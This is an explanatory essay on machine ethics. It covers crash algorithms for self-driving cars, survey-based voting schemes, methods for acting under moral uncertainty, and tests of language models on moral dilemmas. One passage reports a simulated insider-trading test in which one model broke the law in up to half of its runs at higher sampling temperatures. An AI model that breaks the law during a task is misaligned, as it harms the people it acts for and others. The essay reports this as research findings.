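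Another objection is that if a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, maximin directs it at the one wearing a helmet, because she is more likely to survive. Maximising the total does the same. Leben answers that nobody would stop wearing a helmet for this reason, because helmets protect riders in far more crashes than they would lead a car to hit the wearer. That seems right. He also denies that the car "targets" the rider, since the aim is to raise the lowest chance of survival. This is less persuasive, because the car still hits her, and does so because she took precautions.

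The way harm is measured matters when a surgeon could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five dying patients. If the scores are final chances of survival, each option leaves somebody at zero, and leximin breaks the tie in favour of the five. Leben's scores avoid this result because they measure how far an act changes each person's condition. The five are already dying, so they lose nothing if the surgeon refuses, but the healthy person would lose their life if the surgeon went ahead.

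But the result depends on when the measurement starts. In the trolley problem, Leben scores the five people on the track as losing 99 points each if nobody pulls the switch, although they too are already in mortal danger. If the measurement started after the trolley began to roll, their loss would be zero and the rule would forbid diverting the trolley. Applying leximin this way requires a reason for treating the two groups differently that the scores do not provide.

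### Sharing out risk on every journey

Engineers often object that cars almost never face a choice between two certain crashes. Small choices about risk, by contrast, are constant. A car that gives a cyclist more room may move closer to an oncoming lorry. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner for these choices, which treats a dilemma as an extreme case of ordinary driving. At each time step, it does the following:

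1. It generates many possible trajectories for the car.
2. A neural network predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is, which yields a probability of collision.
3. The planner estimates the harm to each person in that collision, from 0 to 1, and multiplies it by the probability. Each person's risk on a trajectory is the highest value reached along it.
4. It sets aside trajectories that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless no others remain.
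5. It chooses the trajectory with the lowest cost, which combines risk with travel time and comfort. In an emergency, only risk counts.

The harm estimate depends mainly on how sharply a collision changes a person's speed. If A and B collide, the change for A is

Δv = (mass of B ÷ combined mass) × relative speed

When a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 80 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 47 km/h and the car's by less than 3 km/h. Curves fitted to American crash records convert these changes in speed into probabilities of serious injury. People inside and outside vehicles have separate curves. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left out age and gender.

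The cost of risk has several parts. The utilitarian part is the average risk to everyone. Another part is the average difference between people's risks, which penalises inequality. A third, called maximin, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable. Because this would outweigh the other parts, it is raised to a power that shrinks it.

The size of that power can determine what the car does. Suppose that passing close to a cyclist carries a 1% chance of a collision, with harm of 0.6 to the cyclist and 0.02 to the car's passenger. Moving out carries a 0.5% chance of hitting a lorry, with harm of 0.8 to the passenger and 0.1 to the lorry driver. With equal weights, these illustrative figures give the following costs, in thousandths.

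| Part of the cost | Close to cyclist | Close to lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Inequality | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Greatest harm, to the power 10 | 6.0 | 107.4 |
| Greatest harm, to the power 30 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Total with power 10 | 12.1 | 111.5 |
| Total with power 30 | 6.1 | 5.4 |

The car passes close to the cyclist when the power is 10 and moves towards the lorry when it is 30. Few members of the public would recognise this setting as a moral choice. Geisslinger and colleagues say society should agree on the weights and the maximum acceptable risk, but they do not recommend figures for either.

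The last part of the cost function gives less weight, but never zero, to the risk of a person who is responsible for the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules. The paper concedes that a program can hardly tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life.

They compared the planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Each drove through 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less.

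The simulated crashes are less encouraging. The ethical planner did well on the quantity it was minimising, but total harm to people outside the car was similar under the selfish planner. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this gap to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The trials do not show that the ethical planner would prevent injuries to cyclists. They also could not test how it handles responsibility, because the other traffic did not react to the car.

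In a Technical University of Munich press release, Poszler says that relying on traditional ethical theories alone led to a dead end, because in many traffic situations every option violates some principle. The planner gives each principle a weight, so it can always choose an option. This turns the disagreement between theories into one about weights, which is progress because people can compromise on weights without agreeing on a theory.

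Risk may also be shared unfairly overall even when each encounter is fair. Rawls's principle requires inequalities to benefit the worst-off, and *Towards Just AI Systems* argues that this can hold within every system but fail when the systems are taken together. For example, a cyclist who meets two hundred cars on the way to work might get a fair share of risk from each and still bear far more in total than any driver.

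Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends the much simpler rule that a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path if doing so would put others at risk. People on the pavement would know that no car would mount it to save somebody else. Taken literally, though, the rule would forbid nearly every swerve, since almost any movement in traffic puts somebody at slightly greater risk. It would need a risk threshold, much like the maximum acceptable risk.

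### Letting the public vote

Public opinion might provide the weights if theory cannot. The Moral Machine, a website built by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked visitors to judge crashes like the one above. According to *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019), each question involved a car, usually with failed brakes, and the visitor chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. The characters at risk differed in number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and some were pets.

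In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues reported about 40 million decisions made by visitors to the Moral Machine website from 233 countries and territories. Visitors strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, although the preference for the young was weaker in many Asian countries. Because the visitors were volunteers, even this large sample may not represent the public.

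Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues turned these answers into a decision procedure in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018). It has four steps:

1. Collect each voter's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Learn a model of each voter. The model gives every feature of an outcome a weight, such as the value of saving a child, and adds the weights up to score the outcome. A random element allows for inconsistent answers.
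3. Average the weights of all 1.3 million voters to get one summary model.
4. When a dilemma arises, score the available options with the summary model and choose the highest.

The second step lets the system predict votes on crashes that nobody has judged, and the third makes it fast enough to use in a car. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a wide class of voting rules would elect the option with the highest average score.

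However, averaging can override a majority. Suppose a car can save either one child or two adults. Two voters give a child a weight of 3 and an adult 2, so both prefer to save the adults, by 4 to 3. A third voter gives a child 12 and an adult 2. The average weights are then 6 and 2, so the car saves the child, by 6 to 4. In the researchers' tests, the summary model nearly always agreed with a full vote among the individual models, so such cases seem uncommon. They would matter most where a minority feels strongly.

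Leben objects to the questions themselves. He accepts physical facts that affect survival, but he says asking whether to save an executive or a homeless person tests people's prejudices. Designers could delete the social features before training, although the public would then no longer be deciding everything. Another difficulty is that visitors judged one crash at a time, while a program applies the same policy to every crash. Someone might save a child in one picture and still reject a policy that put older people in greater danger each time they crossed a road.

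### Correcting the voters' mistakes

Hospitals already have to rank people for kidneys, and they usually have more time to decide than a self-driving car does. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021), by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg, proposes a hybrid of surveys and machine learning, meant to improve people's judgements before using them. Researchers first ask people which features of patients should and should not affect who gets a kidney. They tidy the list and present pairs of patients who differ on those features. A program then learns how much weight each respondent gives to each feature and combines the individual models into a group model.

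The researchers then try to estimate what people would have chosen if they had been better informed, more consistent and impartial. Ignorance is the easiest fault to correct, because they can explain the medical facts and ask again. To correct bias, they look for features that influence people's choices even though people say those features should not.

For example, suppose a respondent's choices fit a rule that gives patients one point for each year of life they would gain and two for each year they have waited. Patient A would gain 12 years and has waited one, for a score of 14. Patient B would gain eight and has waited four, for a score of 16. But the program also finds that the respondent subtracts four points from patients who speak no English. B speaks none, so B's score falls to 12 and A gets the kidney. If the respondent agrees that language should not matter, the program removes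 the deduction and B gets the kidney.

This improves on counting votes because it holds people to standards they themselves accept. It works less well when a bias is indirect. If doctors refer some groups for transplants later than others, those groups spend less time on the waiting list, and removing the deduction for language will not help them. The designer must also decide what counts as a bias. Some people regard favouring younger patients as prejudice, and others think fairness requires it because the young have had less life. If respondents disagree on this, the designer must settle it with either a vote or a moral theory, which the method was supposed to avoid.

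A related project, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), limits the influence of public judgements on kidney exchanges, in which patients whose willing donors are incompatible swap donors with each other. Rachel Freedman and colleagues surveyed people on how age, drinking and general health should affect priority, and used the answers only to choose between plans that provided the largest possible number of transplants. Contested preferences therefore can't reduce the total number of transplants, though a particular patient may still miss out because of them. Researchers have since asked language models to make kidney allocation choices too.

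### Are dilemmas suitable tests?

The philosopher Travis LaCroix argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) that it is a misuse of thought experiments to treat them as a benchmark, a set of problems with known answers for scoring a machine. Philosophers compare diverting a trolley with pushing someone in front of it to find out which differences between cases matter morally, and the comparison is useful because the answers are in dispute. A benchmark needs correct answers. If designers use the majority's survey answers instead, a high score shows only that the machine agrees with the majority. Noothigattu and colleagues' tests, for example, measured how well one model of the votes matched another.

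One reply is that agreement with the public is worth measuring, because people will have to share the roads with these cars. LaCroix can accept that as long as nobody calls the score a measure of ethics. A better reply is that some tests don't require an answer to the dilemma. A tester could show a car the same crash twice, changing only a pedestrian's skin colour, and check whether it makes the same choice. This requires agreement that skin colour is irrelevant, which is much easier to get than agreement on whom to hit. Such tests can expose unfairness, but they can't show that a car chooses well, because a car that always hit the nearest person would pass them all.

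### What companies and lawmakers have decided

Car companies have mostly avoided the question. According to Leben, a Mercedes-Benz manager said in 2016 that a car sure of saving only one person should "save the one in the car", and the press then accused the company of being willing to run over children. Martins Martinho (2022), in *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, compared academic writing with companies' reports and found that the companies did not address trolley-style dilemmas directly, though some alluded to unavoidable crashes. They preferred to rely on traffic rules and collision avoidance, which also limit their liability. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, thinks that academics have the wrong priorities, because attention to trolley problems hides design choices that matter far more morally.

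More recently, the trolley problem has become a metaphor for whole fleets of driverless cars. Streetsblog's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) criticises a remark by Tekedra Mawakana, a co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, for what it regards as a utilitarian attitude that some deaths are acceptable if the cars will eventually prevent many more. The choice here is whether to deploy the technology, and the people put at risk include pedestrians who never agreed to it. The number of lives saved overall is relevant to that choice, but it does not show who is at greater risk than before.

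Lawmakers have set general safety standards. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires driverless cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and a United Nations framework quoted by Geisslinger and colleagues says an automated vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk". Neither standard specifies whom a car should hit if it can't avoid hitting someone.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires an accident-avoidance system that puts human life above other interests and, where danger to human lives is unavoidable, does not weight those lives by personal characteristics. This rules out many of the factors tested in the Moral Machine experiment. It is less clear whether the law permits Leben's method, which uses a person's age to estimate their chance of surviving a collision. The estimate is a medical prediction, but under maximin it could lead a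 car to hit a younger person because an older one would be more likely to die.

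## What should a machine do if it does not know which moral theory is right?

People who disagree about how to distribute harm often also disagree about moral theory, and nobody can prove that their theory is right. Some researchers conclude that designers should assign some confidence to each of several theories and let them all influence the machine's choice, instead of having it follow only one.

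Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral theory is correct, as opposed to not knowing the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows what the money would do, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know whether she has to give it away. The care robot's designers are in a similar position if they don't know how much weight a patient's refusal deserves.

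### Why hedge instead of choosing a theory?

Kyle Bogosian argued in 2017 that machine ethics projects had failed to deal with the widespread disagreement among moral philosophers, and that the proper response was to build machines that are fundamentally uncertain about morality. Ecoffet and Lehman note in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that his work was the first discussion of moral uncertainty in AI, though it offered no concrete algorithms or experiments.

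A designer could instead equip an agent with several theories and let it switch between them. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) sets out four theories in a machine-readable format so that an agent can reason with whichever one its owner holds. In one of its cases, a railway company's control system can divert a runaway train from five people towards one worker. Utilitarianism recommends diverting the train. Egoism, applied to the company's interests, does too, because one death would bring less bad publicity than five. Kantianism and divine command theory recommend leaving the train alone. Switching suits an owner with firm views, but it doesn't help one who is unsure, and it ignores what the worker thinks.

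Someone who is unsure could follow the theory that seems most likely to be right. MacAskill and colleagues object that the result depends on how one counts theories. Suppose Sophie is 60% confident in utilitarianism and 40% confident in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. If she follows the theory she finds most likely, she should kill the one person. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30%. The theory that forbids killing is now the most likely, so she should not kill, although killing is still right under both versions of utilitarianism.

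MacAskill and colleagues also describe Susan, who has three options. She knows that one is slightly wrong. Each of the others has an even chance of being right or deeply wrong. Choosing the slight wrong seems conscientious. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman objects that false moral beliefs do not excuse anyone, since a person who is certain that an atrocity is right is still to blame for it. MacAskill and colleagues agree about the person who is certain, but reply that Susan has done her best with the moral evidence. A machine's designers can use this defence only if they have also done their best with the moral evidence, because they set the machine's confidence in each theory.

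### Adding up choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues' default rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. A theory's choiceworthiness score for an act represents the strength of the reasons for that act if the theory is correct. Credence in a theory is the degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. For each act, the machine calculates

Expected choiceworthiness = Σ (credence in the theory × the theory's score for the act)

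and it picks the act with the highest result.

In the case of the refused dose, with a 40% risk of severe pain, the earlier utilitarian totals favour notifying the doctor. Suppose the designer has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a theory that considers only the patient's autonomy. Under the autonomy theory, accepting the refusal scores 0, a reminder scores −0.5 because it puts mild pressure on the patient, and notifying the doctor behind the patient's back scores −2. These scores are illustrative, like those in the other calculations on this case.

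| Act | Utilitarian score | Autonomy score | Expected choiceworthiness | With autonomy scores doubled | With autonomy scores divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | −1.60 | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| Remind | −1.00 | −0.5 | −0.80 | −1.00 | −0.60 |
| Notify | −0.95 | −2 | −1.37 | −2.17 | −0.58 |

With the original scores, the robot reminds the patient, although neither theory ranks that option first. Hedging looks best in cases like this, because a reminder is almost as good as notifying under one theory and only a minor wrong under the other.

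The last two columns show the main difficulty. The robot accepts the refusal if the designer doubles the autonomy scores and notifies the doctor if the designer divides them by 100. Yet neither change affects what the autonomy theory recommends or the relative sizes of the gaps between acts. Many theories fix only those relative sizes, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Neither theory specifies how many units of disrespect equal a day of pain. Another problem, raised in *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009), is that many moral theories deny that one should always maximise expected utility.

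A theory with very high stakes can also dominate the sum, a problem known as fanaticism. Suppose the designer moves 0.01 of credence from the autonomy theory to a stricter one that gives −1,000 to any interference with a competent refusal. Reminding and notifying each lose 10 points, so the robot accepts the refusal because of a theory that the designer thinks is 99% likely to be false.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem mathematically and proposes rules that avoid it. One rule picks the act with the highest trimmed mean, an average that leaves out extreme scores. If the robot discards the top and bottom 5% of credence for each act, it goes back to reminding the patient. Another picks the act with the highest median score. The median also ignores the strict theory, but because utilitarianism has more than half the credence,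 every act's median score is its utilitarian score. The robot therefore notifies the doctor, and the ordinary autonomy theory has no influence.

### Putting theories on a common scale

A designer can remove the effect of arbitrary units by normalising the scores. *The Hard Part Is ∆* (Hughes and Nguyen, 2026) suggests converting each theory's scores to a range from 0 to 1. For example, if a theory's scores for the available acts run from −2 to 6, the program adds 2 to each score and divides by 8. In the medicine case, this gives 0.85 for reminding, 0.60 for notifying and 0.40 for accepting. Multiplying the autonomy scores by any positive number no longer changes the result.

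The drawback is that every theory's largest difference now counts equally, however small it was. If the acts differed on the utilitarian theory by only a minute's irritation, this would have as much influence as the difference between life and death.

Ecoffet and Lehman developed two voting systems for agents trained by reinforcement learning. The systems are meant to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever units it uses.

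In Nash voting, a separate program votes on behalf of each theory and learns to get the best results for it. Each program has the same total number of votes to use over a series of decisions, and the system multiplies its votes by the theory's credence. Variance voting rules out tactical voting. For each theory, the system takes the score for an act, subtracts the theory's average score, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the theory's scores spread. It then weights the results by credence and adds them up. The system measures the spread across all the situations the agent may meet, so a theory still has more influence when its stakes are unusually high.

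Ecoffet and Lehman tested both systems in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. They used a utilitarian theory that counted all harm and a deontological theory that counted only harm the agent caused.

In the classic trolley problem, the agent could divert the trolley from a group of people towards one bystander. With Nash voting, the agent followed whichever theory it had more credence in, regardless of the group's size. With variance voting, it needed less credence in utilitarianism to divert the trolley when the group was larger.

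Another version added a compromise option, so the agent could push a large man onto the track, do nothing, or divert the trolley towards two people. Utilitarianism favoured pushing, deontology favoured doing nothing, and diverting was tolerable under both. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never chose to divert, whereas variance voting did when the agent's credences in the two theories were similar.

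Variance voting failed when the agent could also cause a "doomsday" that would harm a great many people. Neither theory favours this option, yet adding it often changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. For example, an agent might have a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and face only one situation, in which five people are in danger. Without the doomsday option, diverting and doing nothing are two standard deviations apart on each theory, so diverting wins. Adding the option spreads out the utilitarian scores so much that the gap shrinks to 0.03 standard deviations, while the deontological gap shrinks only to 0.22, so doing nothing wins.

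Deleting an option that every theory rejects would fix this example, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to extend the fix to harder cases. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a voting system without chance or a dictator cannot both respect every unanimous preference and ignore irrelevant options. Variance voting respects unanimity, so irrelevant options can affect its result. Adding "give the drug by force" to a care robot's list of options could change how it responds to a refusal, even though it would never use force. This makes the robot harder to predict and gives a tamperer another way to influence it.

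The experiments show how the voting systems behave, but not whether an agent that uses them makes good moral decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman chose the scores themselves and say moral uncertainty still needs trials in more complex and realistic settings.

### A parliament of theories

Toby Newberry and Toby Ord proposed a moral parliament, in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to the credence it is given, and the delegates debate and vote. The delegates believe that a proposal's chance of winning is proportional to its votes, so even a small group can use its votes to bargain. On a hospital ward, the utilitarian delegates might agree that a robot should accept every patient's refusal of a minor medicine, in exchange for the autonomy delegates letting it notify a doctor when a missed dose could be fatal. The AI Safety Book's *Moral Uncertainty* suggests that AI systems could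 simulate such a parliament.

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler designed a moral parliament made of language models. Each delegate represents a moral theory and has three models: one drafts an answer, one revises the other delegates' drafts, and one scores the results from 0 to 1 for agreement with the delegate's theory. The system weights each score by the credence in that theory and picks the answer with the highest total. The final step therefore maximizes expected choiceworthiness, and bargaining occurs only in the revisions.

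Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring, not the bargaining. Three chatbots saw 40 examples with human scores for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, then scored 20 new answers. Their total squared error was 35% to 72% lower than that of chatbots that gave each answer a single moral score. The comparison favoured the three-score chatbots, because the single-score chatbots saw no examples and had to match three different human scores with one number. Ouwerx and colleagues also mention a problem raised by Newberry and Ord, that a parliament's recommendations can be circular across separate choices, favouring A over B, B over C, and C over A.

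### Credences that depend on the situation

A more recent proposal adjusts the credences to the circumstances. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient in the right-hand room or, in the left-hand room, scarce insulin that many diabetics may need if the blockade continues. The robot has little time or computing power to predict how long the blockade will last, so Szabo and Modgil lower the credence in utilitarianism from 0.6 to 0.2 when the robot evaluates the left-hand room.

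| | Left room (insulin) | Right room (patient) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | 1 | 0 |
| Deontological score | 0 | 3 |
| Total with the original credences (0.6 and 0.4) | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Total with the adjusted credences | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The robot saves the patient, but it would have done so without the adjustment.

Szabo and Modgil prove that a rule of this kind can choose an act that every theory ranks below an alternative. In their example, one version of utilitarianism scores the left and right rooms 1 and 0, and another scores them 4 and 3, so both favour the left room (the insulin). But the robot's credences in the two versions are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room and 0.13 and 0.87 for the right. The credence-weighted totals are therefore 2.2 for the left and 2.61 for the right, and the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil defend this result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which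 a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

This defence is unconvincing here. The second set of scores is the first with 3 added to each, and that constant is meaningless unless the two theories share a zero point. Without the added 3, the totals favour the insulin by 1 to 0. The robot's real difficulty is factual uncertainty, because it can't predict the blockade. It could handle that by giving the insulin a utilitarian score that reflects this uncertainty, without changing the credences.

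### Looking back from every outcome

Another approach compares acts without adding up the theories' scores. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that people facing uncertainty should imagine looking back on their decision from each way it might turn out. Someone who takes an apple instead of a coin toss for a free holiday will regret the missed chance. Someone who tosses the coin and loses can still say that the chance was worth taking. Hansson calls this hypothetical retrospection. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned it into an algorithm:

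1. List the possible outcomes of each act and their probabilities.
2. For each outcome, generate the argument that the act was acceptable even though it led there.
3. Compare that outcome with every outcome of the other acts. An attack on the argument succeeds if its outcome violated a principle that the other outcome did not, and its act was also more likely to violate that principle. For utilitarianism, the program asks instead whether the outcome was worse and the act had the lower expected value.
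4. For each act, add up the probabilities of the outcomes whose arguments survive, and choose the act with the highest sum.

Kolker and colleagues tried it on an imaginary university library system. A student is revising the night before a test, and the system knows from other students' records which book would help. If it recommends the book, the student has a 54% chance of passing, compared with 30% otherwise. There is also a 5% chance that the other students will discover how the system used their data. They ran the case with five sets of moral considerations.

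| What counts | Choice | Probability of outcomes with surviving arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Passing (+1) | Recommend | 100% |
| Passing (+1) and discovery (−1) | Recommend | 100% |
| Passing (+1) and discovery (−5) | Stay silent | 100% |
| Passing, with discovery immeasurably more important | Stay silent | 100% |
| Passing (+1), with misuse of data forbidden | Stay silent | 30% |

The last row combines two theories. Every outcome of recommending the book involves misusing data, so no argument for recommending it survives. Staying silent is supported only by the 30% chance that the student passes anyway, but that is enough for the algorithm to choose it. In the third row, the expected values are 0.29 for recommending and 0.30 for staying silent, so a penalty of −4.7 for discovery would have reversed the choice. The tests show that the algorithm can combine theories and give reasons for its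 choices, but nobody checked those choices against independent moral judgements.

In the medicine case, the patient suffers severe pain 40% of the time if the robot accepts the refusal, 20% if it reminds the patient and 10% if it notifies the doctor. Suppose the principles are to avoid severe pain and not to go behind the patient's back. Arguments for accepting survive in 60% of its outcomes, arguments for reminding survive in 80%, and arguments for notifying survive in none, so the robot reminds the patient. The designer never has to express pain and disrespect in common units, but the method cannot treat one violation as more serious than another. If the designer adds a principle against putting any pressure on the patient, no argument for reminding survives, and the robot accepts the refusal.

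Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that combining incompatible theories may produce a "worst of both worlds" solution. They also warn that ranking some goods as immeasurably more important than others gives priority to even a remote chance of the higher good, a problem much like fanaticism.

### Does hedging only move the dispute?

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that designers cannot escape moral theory by combining many people's judgements, because somebody still has to decide whose judgements count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They say that aggregation "merely relocates" the moral problem, often to where it is harder to see. The same objection applies to hedging between theories. Designers choose the theories, credences, scales and rule, and in the medicine case, changing either the scale or the rule alone changed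 what the robot did.

Surveys can supply the credences, as Ecoffet and Lehman suggest. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, use a statistical model that represents moral differences in society as a small number of classes with distinct preferences. But the share of people who hold a view is not the probability that it is true. A designer who uses such shares as credences is pursuing the reasonable aim of a fair compromise, rather than estimating which view is true.

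The best reply is that the remaining dispute can be smaller than the original one. With the original scores for the refused dose, reminding is the best option for any credence in utilitarianism between about 45% and 97%. Two designers could therefore disagree sharply about moral theory and still agree on what the robot should do. The result is more sensitive to the scale, since reminding is no longer the best option once the autonomy scores rise by 80%, but the designers at least know which number they need to discuss.

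Hughes and Nguyen propose that designers set the credences and scales in advance, record them and let outsiders audit them. If small changes to them reverse the choice, the system would stop looking for a single best answer. It would keep its firm limits, require a minimum on every value, and either offer a few options or pass the case to a human. This is sensible for a chatbot deciding how bluntly to deliver a prognosis. It helps less with the refused dose, where passing the case to a human is itself in dispute.

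## How do today's language models handle moral dilemmas?

Few AI agents now in use contain anything like the procedures described so far. Most run on language models, which are trained on text, answer in words and can also act through software tools, such as an email account or a hospital's records. A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, drawing each from probabilities it computes from the text so far. It has no step that lists the options, scores them or breaks a tie unless somebody asks for one.

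A language model's choice in a moral dilemma depends on its training, its developer's written guidance, and the prompt, which is all the text the model receives about the case. Zhu and Lazar (2026) point out in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that training on vast amounts of internet text, followed by further training on instructions and human feedback, produced a good deal of moral reasoning without the purpose-built methods researchers had expected to need.

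A model's moral choices can also depend on the randomness in how it picks words. Operators control this randomness with a setting called temperature, and higher values make unlikely words more common. Few operators would think of it as a moral setting. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) ran a simulated insider-trading case 300 times at each of eleven temperatures. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of runs at the lowest temperature and 53.3% at a middling one, while Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 practically never did. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

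### Written guidance from developers

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced a reorganised version in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which argues that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency (people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves), and care.

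The Model Spec uses a chain of command for conflicts between instructions. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The commentator Mowshowitz adds that users can explicitly override some of the principles, and that the weakest are only defaults (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

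Suppose the care robot runs on an OpenAI model, with the care home as developer and the patient as user. If the care home has told the robot to report every refused dose, that instruction overrides a patient's request to keep quiet, unless one of OpenAI's own boundaries protects the request. The chain of command determines which instruction the robot follows without weighing the patient's autonomy against the harm.

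If the care home has given no instruction, harm minimisation favours notifying the doctor, but human agency favours accepting the refusal. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI wants the model to point out consequences the user may have overlooked, but not to treat its forecast of what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. This suggests the robot should explain the risk, perhaps ask again, and then accept the answer. The utilitarian robot switched from one act to another at specific probabilities, but the passage gives no such thresholds, so it is unclear how the robot should respond if the patient might die.

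Mowshowitz observes that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model much about difficult cases. The goals can also include the company's own interests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since superseded, listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm alongside empowering users and preventing serious harm.

Anthropic calls its guidance for the Claude models a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the principles and rules of action in OpenAI's Model Spec. He thinks the Model Spec's October revision widened the gap, partly because OpenAI cut back sections on loving humanity and being curious. Guidance about character describes the kind of agent the model should be and relies on the model's judgement when values conflict. This may work better in a case that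 nobody foresaw, but it makes the model's choice harder to predict. The difference is one of degree, since OpenAI also relies on judgement where instructions run out, and neither document shows how a model actually behaves.

### Agreement with people

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested language models' moral competence. Three quarters of the papers compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, such as a majority opinion. Only 41% checked whether verdicts stayed the same across similar cases or repeated questions, and 48% asked the models to justify their verdicts.

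Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. A model might notify the doctor whenever most people would, yet decide differently if a nurse writes "declined" instead of "refused". Another might give excellent reasons for notifying the doctor, then equally good reasons for keeping quiet the next time it is asked.

Snoswell and colleagues also found that nearly every test uses a case in which somebody has already picked out the morally relevant facts. Only three papers tested whether a model can detect that it needs more information. The care robot needs this ability because it lacks the patient's reason for refusing.

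A recent test of agreement used the kidney problem from the discussion of surveys. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) describes how Hadi Hosseini's team at Penn State University gave several leading chatbots pairs of hypothetical patients who needed the same kidney. The patients differed in age, number of dependents, health and drinking habits, and hundreds of people had judged the same pairs in earlier studies. Some comparisons varied one trait and others varied several. In some, the chatbot could also choose to flip a coin.

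The chatbots often based their decisions on a single trait, such as drinking, where people weighed several. They almost never chose to flip a coin, although people often did. Hosseini's team presented the study in June 2026, so it does not cover later models.

A chatbot that disagrees with these people is not necessarily wrong, since the studies did not require participants to have medical training. Hosseini suggests that people may choose the coin to avoid responsibility, which is hardly a sign of better judgement. But giving two patients with equal claims the same chance is a good reason to use a coin. A chatbot that always breaks the tie the same way would turn down the same sort of patient every time.

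Harvard's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* reports a similar pattern. Sarah Hubbard, David Kidd and Andrei Stupu gave versions of GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Claude three kinds of choice from an earlier psychology experiment:

- routine trade-offs between two everyday goods, such as a shorter commute and more money
- taboo trade-offs between an everyday good and a sacred value, such as profit and workers' safety
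- tragic trade-offs between two sacred values, such as workers' safety and protecting the environment

Like people, the chatbots rated tragic trade-offs as harder than taboo ones. Yet they gave almost the same answer to the tragic ones every time, putting human safety above the environment, education and employment. Their answers to routine trade-offs varied. Kidd concludes that their ambivalence is "purely superficial" and compares them to a politician who pretends to agonise before making a predictable choice.

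The comparison is a little unfair, because a doctor can find every decision to end treatment painful and still decide similar cases in the same way. But the uniform answers show that the stated difficulty had little influence on the choice, so a user shouldn't take it as a sign of careful deliberation. Kidd himself calls these chatbots "now outdated". The study recommends that chatbots point out the moral ambiguity in tragic trade-offs and decline to recommend anything. That suits an adviser better than a care robot, which has to choose.

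Agreement also depends on which options the test offers. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added two options to each of 307 two-option dilemmas. One was a compromise between the original options, and the other reframed the problem, for example by bringing in a person the original had left out. People wrote the new options for 164 of the dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the rest.

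| Who chose | Chose an addition by a human | Chose an addition by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| 15 language models, on average | 41.0% | 82.0% |

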